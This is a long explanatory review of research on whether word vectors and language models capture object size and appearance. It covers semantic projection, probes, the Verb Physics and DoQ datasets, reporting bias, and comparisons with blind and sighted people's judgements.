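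*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), a study of models that link text with images, offers an explanation. Almost all the vectors in such a model share a large common component, and subtracting one opposite from the other cancels it. In the two-number example, "small" is (2, 2) + (−1, 1) and "large" is (2, 2) + (1, −1), so the shared (2, 2) disappears from the difference. Suppose "cow" is (5, 4), with a bigger shared part than the other animals. It scores 0.71 on the line between the opposites, the same as the horse. But it scores 6.0 when projected onto "large" alone, while the whale scores only 4.1.

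Subtraction also has a drawback. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, note that opposites tend to have neighbouring vectors. This follows from the distributional hypothesis, because people write about small houses and large houses in much the same contexts. The difference between the two vectors is therefore short, and much of it can come from incidental differences in how people use the two words.

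### Removing the extremes

A few very large and very small objects could produce a high correlation even if the projection ranked everything in between at random. To check for this, Grand and colleagues removed up to ten of the most extreme items from each pairing that had a significant result. In the preprint, this lowered the median r from .62 to .50. Agreement among the raters also fell, from .80 to .66, because people find middling cases harder to judge. The median r was still roughly three-quarters of the rater agreement, so the researchers concluded that extreme items raise the correlation only to the extent that people are surer about them.

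The figures in the published version support this less clearly. The median r fell from .61 to .47, while agreement, now measured between halves of the raters, fell only from .95 to .90. Dividing r by agreement gives a decline from .64 to .52. The researchers found no significant difference between the two declines (p = .14), but this does not show that they are equal. The projection clearly still works without the extremes, though some of its success may depend on them.

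### Choosing the opposites

Nothing in the method determines which words should define a scale. Grand and colleagues picked theirs by intuition, and so did most researchers who have used such lines. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, point out that the choice of words, their number and the way they are combined all strongly affect the result. The problem has a name, "bad seeds", from a 2021 paper by Antoniak and Mimno. (Seeds are the words that define the two ends.)

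Intuition can be a poor guide to choosing seeds. In *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) wanted a scale for how strongly a verb implies a deliberate actor, as "play" does and "freeze" does not. They tried many words as seeds and kept those that best predicted how the verbs behave in sentences. These were "think", "you", "he", "she" and "causally" at one end and "affected" at the other. "Deliberate", "intentional" and "agent" did not help. For a second scale of whether an event has a natural end, "completely" helped but "complete" did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the words and judged the fit on the same verbs.

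Researchers can check seeds without human ratings. Lucy and colleagues leave out one seed, build the line from the others, and see whether the missing word falls nearer its own end. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a reliability score that uses simulated documents whose vocabulary shifts step by step. However, six seeds could be perfectly consistent and still define a direction that has more to do with importance than with physical size.

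### Adjusting the line with human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki left the seeds as they were and corrected the direction with ratings of other words. They looked for a direction f that makes the following sum small:

sum over rated words of (w · f − c × y − b)²

Here w is a word's vector, y is its human rating, and c and b are constants that convert ratings into positions along f. This is a linear probe that predicts opinions. It overfits because it has 300 weights and most categories have only about 50 words. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, they still got a perfect fit every time.

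They therefore added a second term that keeps f close to the line between the opposites, d:

total = α × (sum above) + (1 − α) × [1 − cos(f, d)]

Low values of α, which give the opposites more weight, worked well. The second term works like the penalty in ridge regression, except that it pulls the direction towards an informed guess instead of zero. In the best version, Erk and Apidianaki also treated the seeds as extra rated words, with ratings just beyond the highest and lowest that people had given.

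They tested this on the ratings and GloVe vectors from the original study, holding out a fifth of the words at a time.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 49% |
| Word frequency | 58% |
| Opposites only | 64% |
| Ratings only | 54% |
| Ratings, kept close to the line | 65% |
| The same, with seeds as rated words | 80% |

The best version beat plain projection on all 50 pairings in the test. The gain averaged 27 percentage points in the fifth of pairings where plain projection did worst, compared with under 2 points in the fifth where it did best. For US states by cost, the score rose from 46% to 83%, while for first names by gender it stayed at 87%.

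However, this score overstates the benefit of adjusting the direction, because it includes pairs of one held-out word and one training word, and the fit has already put the training words in roughly the right places. If the training words were in exactly the right order, putting every held-out word in the middle of the list would get about 75% of these mixed pairs right. Neu and colleagues repeated the test with slightly different GloVe vectors and scored it both with and without the mixed pairs. Without them, the opposites alone got 62.9% of pairs right and the adjusted direction got 70.1%. With them, the scores were 63.1% and 77.9%, so about half of the apparent gain came from including the mixed pairs. Their own new method, which learns to put words in order without matching the exact ratings, got 70.3% of the held-out pairs right.

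The improvement also seems modest when measured by the errors in the predicted ratings. Erk and Apidianaki standardised the ratings to a variance of 1, so guessing the average for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. Their best version had an error of 0.7 with GloVe vectors. With BERT vectors, its error was 2.0, which is worse than guessing the average, even though it ordered 71% of the pairs correctly.

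The table gives the three full rankings published for one test of 13 held-out animals, where 1 is the smallest.

| Animal | Human ratings | Opposites only | Adjusted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Ant | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Butterfly | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Goldfish | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Hamster | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chipmunk | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Bird | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Crow | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Dog | 9 | 6 | 10 |
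| Monkey | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Seal | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Mammoth | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Whale | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The line between opposites puts 49 of the 78 pairs (63%) in the right order. Nearly all of its success comes from pairs that include the whale or the mammoth. Among the other 11 animals, it gets 27 of 55 pairs right, which is no better than chance, and it ranks an ant above a crow. Thirteen animals are a small sample, and the projection did better on the full set of 34, but the test with extreme items was meant to rule out this kind of failure. "Mammoth" probably also scores higher because it is an adjective that means huge, as Erk and Apidianaki note. The adjusted direction gets 64 of the 78 pairs right, and 42 of the 55 that exclude the whale and the mammoth.

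Using ratings of other animals to help set the direction improves the ranking, but it then no longer comes from text and a handful of opposites alone. Models trained directly on size comparisons rely even more on added size data. The adjusted direction still uses the same vectors, so its success on held-out words shows that they contain information about size that the simple line misses. A low score from semantic projection therefore does not prove that the information is absent, because the opposites may have been badly chosen.

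### Size mixed with strength

Recent studies have applied the same method to language models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used the models' input vectors, which are static, like those of GloVe. They built 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, each from ten pairs of opposites, and compared the projections of 301 words onto these scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In the Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from .3 to .7.

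*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examines the internal vectors of two Llama models, using 360 words and 32 scales. Every correlation was above .3, and the best were above .8. The model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 70 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with those for animals or cities, because the words in the survey are of many different kinds, and telling an army from a puppy by size is easier than ranking a seal against a dog.

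The 2025 study also found that the scales overlap. People tend to rate strong things as big and soft things as kind, and the directions in the models show similar associations. Many pairs of directions in one Gemma model had cosines between .1 and .3, and pairs with higher correlations in the human ratings tended to have higher cosines (r = .76). When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the vectors to remove these overlaps, the average fit with human ratings fell by about a fifth.

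The overlap also affects a model's answers. When the researchers moved a word's vector along one direction and asked the model about the word on another scale, the answers shifted in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, the shift averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

An animal could score high on size partly because people write about it as strong or dangerous. If human raters make the same association, this error raises the correlation with their ratings, so only a comparison with measured sizes could reveal it.

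## Learning size comparisons and measured quantities

Ratings on a slider can show that people think a seal is bigger than a dog, but not how many kilograms heavier it is. Saying which of two objects is larger is easier than putting many objects in order, which is easier than giving a size in metres or a weight in kilograms.

A model can make larger errors on comparisons than on other size tasks and still answer correctly. For example, a horse weighs about 25,000 times as much as a mouse, so a model that puts the mouse at 1 kg and the horse at 10 kg is wrong about both by a factor of 50 but still picks the heavier animal. To order a long list, a model also has to get close pairs right, such as the dog and the seal. A direction in the vector space gives every object a score, so in principle it can provide both comparisons and orderings.

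The scores have no units, so kilograms must come from objects of known weight. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of weight, then

log₁₀(weight in kg) = a + b × score

and two known objects are enough to find a and b. Suppose a mouse of 0.02 kg scores −1 and a horse of 500 kg scores 1. Then a is 0.5 and b is 2.2, and an animal that scores 0 should weigh 3.2 kg, which is about right for a cat. But an error of only 0.45 in the score makes the predicted weight wrong by a factor of ten. A static vector also gives one score to all cars, including toy ones.

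### Measurements from web pages and photographs

An early system for comparing sizes used no word vectors at all. Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016), in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, searched the web for patterns such as "[object] is * [unit] tall" and collected the numbers that filled the gap. They also downloaded photographs from Flickr that showed two of their objects together. A program drew a box around each object and estimated its distance from the camera, which gave

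relative size = (area of box 1 / area of box 2) × (distance 1 / distance 2)²

The distances are squared because an object twice as far away fills a quarter of the area.

Few photographs show a sofa next to a tree, but many show a cat with one or the other. The researchers therefore linked only objects that often appear together, and made sure that at least two separate chains of links connected any two objects. They could then compare a sofa with a tree by comparing each to a cat.

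They assumed that the logarithm of an object's size follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and looked for the values that best fitted all the numbers and photographs. The probability that A is larger than B is then

P(A > B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A is typically three times as large as B and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is 94%.

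The test set had 486 pairs drawn from 41 objects. The model got 75.3% right from text alone, 78.4% from photographs alone and 83.5% from both. An older text method, which used the same search patterns but assumed that sizes themselves follow a bell curve, got 63.4%. A bell curve fits object sizes poorly because it allows negative sizes and makes an apple of twice the normal size about as unlikely as one of almost no size.

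The pairs were fairly easy because Bagherinezhad and colleagues dropped comparisons that people disagreed about or found "not obvious". The model still made some odd estimates, such as a 34% chance that a tree is larger than an SUV.

### Sizes that verbs imply

People rarely write that a house is bigger than a person, an example of reporting bias, but "Tyler entered his house" implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017) used such clues in *Verb Physics* to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. For instance, "x threw y" suggests that x is larger, heavier and slower than y.

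Forbes and Choi took 100 common action verbs and found 813 sentence patterns, or frames, in which the verbs occur. They collected 3,656 pairs of objects that fill these frames more often than chance predicts. Crowd workers judged which object in each pair had more of each attribute, or whether the two were about equal, and did the same for x and y in each frame. After they removed pairs without a majority answer or a meaningful relation, Forbes and Choi had 2,184 to 2,586 pairs for each attribute, made up of only about 210 different objects.

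Their model is a network of questions, such as whether a person is larger than a basketball and whether x is larger than y in "x threw y". If the text often mentions people throwing basketballs, the model links these two questions, so evidence for an answer to one makes the same answer to the other more likely. It also links questions about similar objects, measuring similarity with GloVe vectors, and can link attributes that go together, such as size and weight. The model starts with a small number of human answers and uses the links to update the probabilities of other answers.

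Yang, Birnbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Commonsense Properties from Embeddings with Limited Human Guidance*, dropped the verbs. Their model joins the vectors of the two objects end to end and multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, W. This produces a vector that the model can compare with the vectors for "small", "similar" and "big":

score for "big" = big · W(A, B)

The label with the highest score is the answer to how A compares with B.

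Both studies trained on about 5% of the object pairs and tested on half of them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Size | Weight | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | .51 | .55 | .51 |
| Forbes and Choi, GloVe vectors only | .71 | .67 | .66 |
| Forbes and Choi, with 65 labelled frames | .68 | .70 | .66 |
| Forbes and Choi, with 188 labelled frames | .75 | .76 | .70 |
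| Yang and colleagues, GloVe | .76 | .75 | .72 |
| Yang and colleagues, word2vec | .76 | .76 | .72 |
| Yang and colleagues, language-model vectors | .80 | .79 | .76 |

The verbs improved the average only when people had labelled 188 frames, and then by just 4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did slightly better with GloVe vectors and no labelled frames, possibly because the vector for "basketball" already reflects how often words like "threw" occur near it. Their best vectors came from the output layer of a language model. These are also static, because the layer stores one fixed vector for each word.

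Verbs can also be misleading. Forbes and Choi point out that an army can "contain" a revolution, which has no physical size. The speed comparison implied by "catch" depends on what is caught, since a player is faster than a runner they catch but slower than a baseball they catch.

The model takes the words "small" and "big" as part of its input, so Yang and colleagues could test it on an attribute it had never trained on by replacing them with that attribute's opposites. Trained each time on the other four attributes, the model got 74% of comparisons right for size, 73% for weight and 58% for speed. An untrained method that checked which of the opposites the objects' vectors were closer to got 37% for size. Training on weight probably helped the model a lot with size, since larger objects are usually heavier.

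The choice of opposites mattered here, as it does for semantic projection. Accuracy on size ranged from 69% with "large" and "little" to 76% with "large" and "small". When the training data included about a hundred labelled size comparisons, accuracy was 80% with every combination tested, so these comparisons can apparently make up for poorly chosen opposites.

### From comparisons to an order

A model trained only on pairs can still produce a full ranking. Yang and colleagues ran each pair through their model in both orders and averaged the results. Since the model is linear up to its final step, the averaged answer depends on a single score s for each object:

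log [P(A is smaller) / P(A is larger)] = s(A) − s(B)

Here s is a weighted sum of the numbers in an object's vector. The published smallness scores for five objects picked at random put them in a plausible order from largest to smallest: 0.08 for a restaurant, 0.42 for a gully, 1.18 for a lung, 4.04 for a bow and 14.49 for scissors.

Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, used an even simpler model. It subtracts one object's vector from the other's and applies a linear probe, without using opposites. On the development set of Verb Physics, a setup close to this one with GloVe vectors got 82% of size comparisons and 77% of all comparisons right. The model of Yang and colleagues got 80% and 76%.

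Goel and colleagues found that their models put all the objects in one consistent order. For a linear probe, this has to be true. The probe calculates

w · (A − B) = w · A − w · B

so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The finding is more informative for their networks with an extra layer, which could have contradicted themselves. With GloVe vectors, these gave completely consistent orders too.

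A single ranking by size is less useful for recognising objects of about the same size, because it does not define how small a difference counts as equal. The GloVe probe got only 33% of such pairs right, though this may also be because they made up a tenth of the training examples.

### When test pairs share objects with training pairs

Verb Physics has thousands of pairs but only about 210 objects, so most objects in the test pairs also occur in training. If "house" is the larger object in nine out of ten of the training pairs that include it, a model can learn to answer "house" whenever the word appears. It will then compare a house and a lamp correctly without any information about lamps, but it will get a house and a mountain wrong.

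Levy, Remus and colleagues call this lexical memorization in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015). They studied classifiers that decide whether one thing is a kind of another, as a cat is a kind of animal. The classifiers mostly learned which words are typical category names. When the researchers swapped words between pairs to make mismatches such as "banana" and "animal", the classifiers accepted these almost as often as the real pairs.

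A linear classifier on two joined vectors adds up a contribution from each word, and no term in the sum depends on how the words are related. This is a serious flaw for learning categories but not for comparing sizes, which depends only on the difference between two separate properties. However, a model may have memorised a size score for each training object instead of finding it in the vector, and only a test on new objects can show whether it has.

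In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) found that about 95% of the development and test examples in Verb Physics contained an object from the training set. Another 4% or so followed logically from training examples. For example, if a person is heavier than a fox and a fox is heavier than a goose, a person must be heavier than a goose. When they divided the data again without these overlaps, the accuracy of the best existing model fell from 76% to about 70%. The new training set was slightly larger than the old one, so a lack of examples does not explain the drop.

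Memorization therefore accounts for some of the score, but the vectors must contribute too. In Goel and colleagues' tests on Verb Physics, choosing each word's most common training answer scored 64%, compared with 77% for the GloVe probe. They then trained the probe on Verb Physics and tested it on the 486 pairs that Bagherinezhad and colleagues had collected, where only about a third of the words had appeared in training. The probe got 88% right, more than the original system did with text and photographs.

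A probe that received only one of the two words still got about 74% of those pairs right. That is close to what real knowledge of one object's size would achieve, so the score alone doesn't show that the probe used a shortcut. Someone who knew exactly where one object ranked, and nothing about the other, would be right about 75% of the time on random pairs, because the largest object on a list is larger than all the others and a middling one is larger than about half of them.

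Whether overlap between training and test words is unfair also depends on the purpose of the test. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, a 2016 paper on category words, argues that in practice a model is often given a new pair of words that appeared separately in its training data, and can make good use of what it learned about each. But a test of what the vectors contain has to use new objects.

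The labels in Verb Physics also had problems. Elazar and colleagues checked a sample of 100 examples and found 47 in which the two things were not comparable, such as one about whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They had people relabel 7,322 examples and discarded 59.5% of them. Yang and colleagues' model scored 87% on the remaining examples.

It did far worse on a new set from Elazar and colleagues, which compared objects of the same kind and kept the training and test objects apart. It scored 57%, while always giving the most common answer would score 50%. The labels may explain part of the difficulty, since people agreed less about these pairs. But the result fits the ranking of animals by semantic projection, which did well on whales and mammoths but no better than chance on the animals in between. Static vectors seem to separate large kinds of things from small kinds much better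 than they rank things within a kind.

### Collecting measurements from text

To get sizes in real units, Elazar and colleagues searched billions of English web pages for measurements. Their program converted the measurements to standard units and recorded which words occurred nearby, ignoring sentences with words such as "not". The resulting dataset, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), has more than 350,000 combinations of a word and a type of measurement that occurred over 1,000 times each. The types include length, mass, speed and price.

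DoQ gives each object a distribution instead of a single number, which suits words like "dog" that cover a wide range of weights. Comparing the medians of two objects' distributions gave the right answer for 87.7% of the 486 pairs from Bagherinezhad and colleagues, about the same as the GloVe probe, and 62% on the new set of similar objects. DoQ needs no training examples, so it cannot memorise which objects are usually the larger of a pair.

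The absolute values were less reliable. Elazar and colleagues widened each median to the nearest powers of ten, so that a car's median speed of 99.7 km/h became a range of 10 to 100 km/h. People judged these ranges typical for 79% of lengths but only 61% of masses. Many errors arise because the program assigns a nearby number to an object even when the number describes something else. In one example, it took the distance in "Everest from nine miles away" as a measurement of Everest.

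### Predicting the order of magnitude

Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, tested whether vectors alone could predict these measurements. They sorted the values in DoQ into 12 ranges, each centred on a power of ten, and trained a linear classifier to predict what share of an object's measurements fell in each range. They used about 76,000 objects with mass data and 245,000 with length data, holding out a tenth at a time for testing.

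The table shows how often the classifier's top choice was the range most common in DoQ. The baseline gives every object the average distribution. The rough upper limit comes from drawing a range at random from the object's own distribution.

| Input | Length | Mass | Mass of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 15% | 30% |
| Word2vec | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| BERT | 42% | 33% | 41% |
| ELMo | 43% | 36% | 43% |
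| Upper limit | 57% | 54% | – |

With word2vec vectors, the classifier found the right range slightly more often than the baseline did. This advantage disappears on a score that also counts how far the predicted distribution is from the right one, so that missing by four powers of ten is worse than missing by one. Lower scores are better, and word2vec got .082 for mass while the baseline got .076. Word2vec was also slightly worse for length and for the mass of animals.

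BERT and ELMo did better, even though their only context was an artificial sentence such as "The X is heavy". Zhang and colleagues think that language models learn magnitudes from numbers that occur near a noun. To test this, they trained a version of BERT on text with every number in scientific notation, which makes the power of ten explicit. This version did better on the distance score (.057 instead of .062 for mass) but not on accuracy (32% instead of 33%), so the evidence is mixed.

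In the same study, comparing objects was much easier than estimating their measurements. Zhang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression to the logarithm of each object's median. With word2vec vectors, it predicted the right range for only 12% of lengths and 20% of masses. But when they used its predictions to compare pairs from the cleaned version of Verb Physics, 74% of the comparisons were correct, close to the 77% for DoQ itself. A regression on weak evidence pulls its predictions towards the average, which makes the magnitudes inaccurate but can preserve their order.

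Most of the objects in these pairs are common nouns that probably occurred in the DoQ training data, so the pairs were not a strict test of new objects. DoQ also records what web pages contain, and people had rejected about two-fifths of its masses, so a probe that fit it perfectly would reproduce those errors.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The results for BERT and ELMo are out of date. The version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues used had 110 million parameters, or learned weights, far fewer than a typical model now. Scores from just before 2025 are out of date too. In *PhysBench* (2025), a test for models that process both images and text, two models from 2024 answered questions about mass: PaliGemma2-3B scored 18% and MiniCPM2.6 scored 59%.

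Some systems that combine a language model with a 3D reconstruction of an object still had difficulty estimating its weight from images. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) cites relative errors of around 80% to 100% for earlier methods of this kind. Guessing zero for every object would give an error of 100%. These methods first estimate the object's volume and material, so their errors do not measure how well the language model alone could estimate its weight.

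Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, trained linear probes on the internal vectors of language models to predict "semantic size", a human rating of how big a word's meaning seems. The probes did better on models that had also trained on images than on text-only ones, possibly because pictures add information about size that text lacks. But the ratings also cover abstract words, and "love" counts as big, so the probes could succeed partly by detecting importance or emotional force.

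Comparing measurements is a separate skill from knowing them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less so when they were close. The correct answer depends on

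log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where the r's are the numbers and the s's are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, this comes to −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models seemed to use two separate clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both quantities to the same unit. Sasaki and colleagues predicted how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred each answer when comparing lengths in metric units. For held-out pairs of similar length, the two clues alone gave an R² of .76, while the true difference gave .02. When the researchers changed the parts of the internal vectors that matched these clues, the answers shifted as expected.

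A model that compares two animals by recalling their weights could make the same kind of mistake, so a wrong answer about a close pair doesn't prove that it hasn't learned the animals' weights. Sasaki and colleagues supplied the measurements in the question, and Yao and colleagues used human ratings, so neither study reports how accurately models give the sizes of everyday objects in metres or kilograms.

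## Which physical facts text records and which it leaves out

Writers rarely state that an elephant is larger than a mouse, because their readers already know it, so most of the size information in word vectors must come from sentences about something else. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things are true and how often people write them down.

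Gordon and Van Durme measured the gap between how often text mentions things and how common they are, mainly using the trillion-word Google collection that Louwerse and Zwaan had used for city names. "Eye" or "eyes" followed "his", "her", "my" or "your" 18.5 million times, and "spleen" only 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed", "was late" 15 times as common as "was on time", and "inhaled" nearly six times as common as "exhaled". For crashes, they could compare the text counts with official figures.

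| Type of crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the collection | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the mentions also cover other years and countries. Still, plane crashes get about a third as many mentions as car crashes, even though there were about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash.

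### Why writers leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. People try to be informative, which the philosopher Paul Grice expressed as a rule that speakers should say as much as their listeners need and no more. People also write about what interests them. They mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, and they report how many people a forest fire killed but not how many chipmunks. The bias varies with the type of text, so an encyclopedia and a novel leave out different things.

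Writers have little reason to say that an elephant is larger than a mouse, since the fact is neither news nor interesting. The words "big" and "small" are limited evidence of which animal is larger, because people use them relative to the kind of thing they are describing. A big mouse is much smaller than a small elephant. If writers mentioned an animal's size only when it was unusual for its kind, and mentioned unusually large and unusually small animals equally often, "big" would appear with "mouse" as often as "small" did, and the same would be true for "elephant". The counts would then not show which animal is larger.

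Semantic projection ranks animals by size better than chance, so real text must contain some information about size. Some writers call elephants huge, but many other sentences depend on size without mentioning it, such as those about mice living in walls, people riding elephants, or a mouse scurrying under a door. A reader can infer from the last example that a mouse is only a few centimetres high, whereas an embedding program only counts which words occur near each other. "Mouse" occurs near words like "scurries", as do the names of other small animals, and these shared contexts can produce a direction for size.

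Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what people normally leave unsaid. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Embeddings ignore the "no" in the last sentence and associate "tree" with "branches", which happens to be right. In the same way, "Molly handed me a blue pencil" associates pencils with an atypical colour.

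PMI corrects for part of the bias by allowing for how rare "spleen" is, so the word can be as strongly associated with words for people as "eye" is. But no formula can restore combinations that nobody writes. Gordon and Van Durme think that some knowledge hardly ever appears in text because people have it before they learn to speak, or learn it along with the words. For example, people rarely write that a solid object keeps its shape, that nothing can be in two places at once, or that if one thing is bigger than another, it isn't also smaller.

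A neural network can partly make up for such gaps by generalising from similar cases. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi tested pre-trained language models that are now old. The models gave better estimates than text counts did for common but unspoken actions and properties, but they overestimated very rare ones, amplifying the bias in their training text.

### Categories and appearance

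Reporting bias should affect some kinds of property more than others. In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (2015), Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues found that word vectors predicted taxonomic properties, such as being a bird, better than attributive ones, such as being yellow.

Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, made a similar comparison with feature norms, which are lists of the properties people name when a psychologist asks them to describe something. They formed their hypothesis on one set of norms and tested it on another, in which 123 people had described 638 things. After removing ambiguous and two-word names, they had 597 things and 775 features, each shared by at least five of the things. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to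 predict from a word's vector whether the thing it names has that feature.

They scored each feature with F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. If ten things are juicy and the model answers "yes" for eight things, six of which are juicy, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%.

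Lucy and Gauthier then compared features of category and function ("is a tool", "does chop") with features of appearance, sound, touch, taste and smell. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for how much higher the median score was for category and function features.

| Vectors | Advantage of category and function (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| Word2vec, 100 billion words | 7.1 to 20.6 |
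| GloVe, 6 billion words | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The perceptual features did worse with two of the three sets of vectors. With the third, the interval for the difference includes zero, and functional features scored far lower than perceptual ones. The absolute scores are probably too high, because Lucy and Gauthier seem to have scored each regression on the same words they fitted it to and used held-out words only to choose the penalty.

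Scores also varied widely within each group. The visual features "has whiskers" and "has a shell" scored above 50%, while "is curved" and "is triangular" scored below it. Many of the high-scoring visual features name parts, such as legs or an engine. Such parts often go with a category, as engines do with vehicles, so a vector that contains the category also contains information about the part. Triangular things have little in common besides their shape. Category gives partial information about size, since vehicles are mostly larger than tools, but mammals include both mice and elephants.

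The scores for individual features in the word2vec and the larger GloVe vectors correlated at .83, even though the two methods used different text. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that either all such methods miss the same properties or the norms are faulty. Reporting bias affects the norms too, because they contain only what people think to mention. If nobody lists "is large" for a bus, a model's correct prediction that a bus is large counts as an error. Lucy and Gauthier therefore think they may have underestimated the vectors on every kind of feature.

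### What people born blind know about animals

People born blind also learn much of what they know about appearance from language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online.

The participants put 13 animals in order of size and 15 in order of height. When Kim and colleagues averaged the answers within each group, the orders were nearly identical. Individual blind people did less well. Their agreement with the online group averaged 50% for size, compared with 81% for the sighted people in the laboratory, and 30% compared with 62% for height. (The measure must be stricter than the share of pairs in the right order, on which guessing would score 50%.)

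Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones ranked elephants as larger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. Rankings from static word vectors are similar: very large animals are placed correctly, but those in the middle are out of order. This similarity suggests that language conveys extreme sizes better than moderate ones, though blind people know far more than a word vector contains.

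Participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, and the sighted group also described their piles. Kim and colleagues scored how easy each property was to put into words. The score was higher when people used few words and agreed on them.

| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | One blind person with the sighted group | One sighted person with the sighted group |
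|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | .11 | .81 | .46 | .60 |
| Skin texture | .17 | .77 | .44 | .74 |
| Colour | .47 | .35 | .12 | .53 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour, even though it is the easiest property to describe. If they mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from an animal's kind and habitat. Someone who learns that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is.

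The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only mammal, while 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot. But an animal's kind cannot explain everything the blind participants knew about size. Kim and colleagues think that people probably learn some facts about individual animals, such as that elephants are among the larger land mammals, from descriptions.

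### How much of this is in word vectors

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), objected that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They compared the cosine similarities between the vectors for animal names with how people had sorted the animals, and checked whether "shark", for example, was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The similarities correlated significantly with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, though much more weakly for colour than for shape. They also correlated with how close the animals' evolutionary relationships are, so people could learn even the categories from patterns in text. Lewis and colleagues did not report a test of size.

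For verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle", similarities between word vectors correlated at .63 with blind people's judgements and .59 with sighted people's. The two groups' judgements correlated at .90 with each other.

In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim and colleagues agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but argued that it works indirectly, by conveying what kind of animal something is. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. The vectors did best on shape, which is easy to infer from an animal's category. Some of the words that Lewis and colleagues had used to test shape, such as "fins" and "wings", practically name the category.

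The comparison with people probably underestimates what the vectors record, because Lewis and colleagues used plain cosines, which recovered much less about city locations than a fitted probe did. A probe for skin texture, tested on held-out animals, might avoid classifying goldfish as feathered, but it would not show whether blind people learn in a similar way.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, questioned the argument about colour because people don't necessarily describe what is easy to describe. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often was untypical for 23 of the 30 animals, as in "white elephant". Only 25% of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the typical one. Blind people could therefore be learning from misleading descriptions. Ostarek and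 colleagues add that inference from kind cannot replace learning from language, because people first have to learn the kinds, probably through language.

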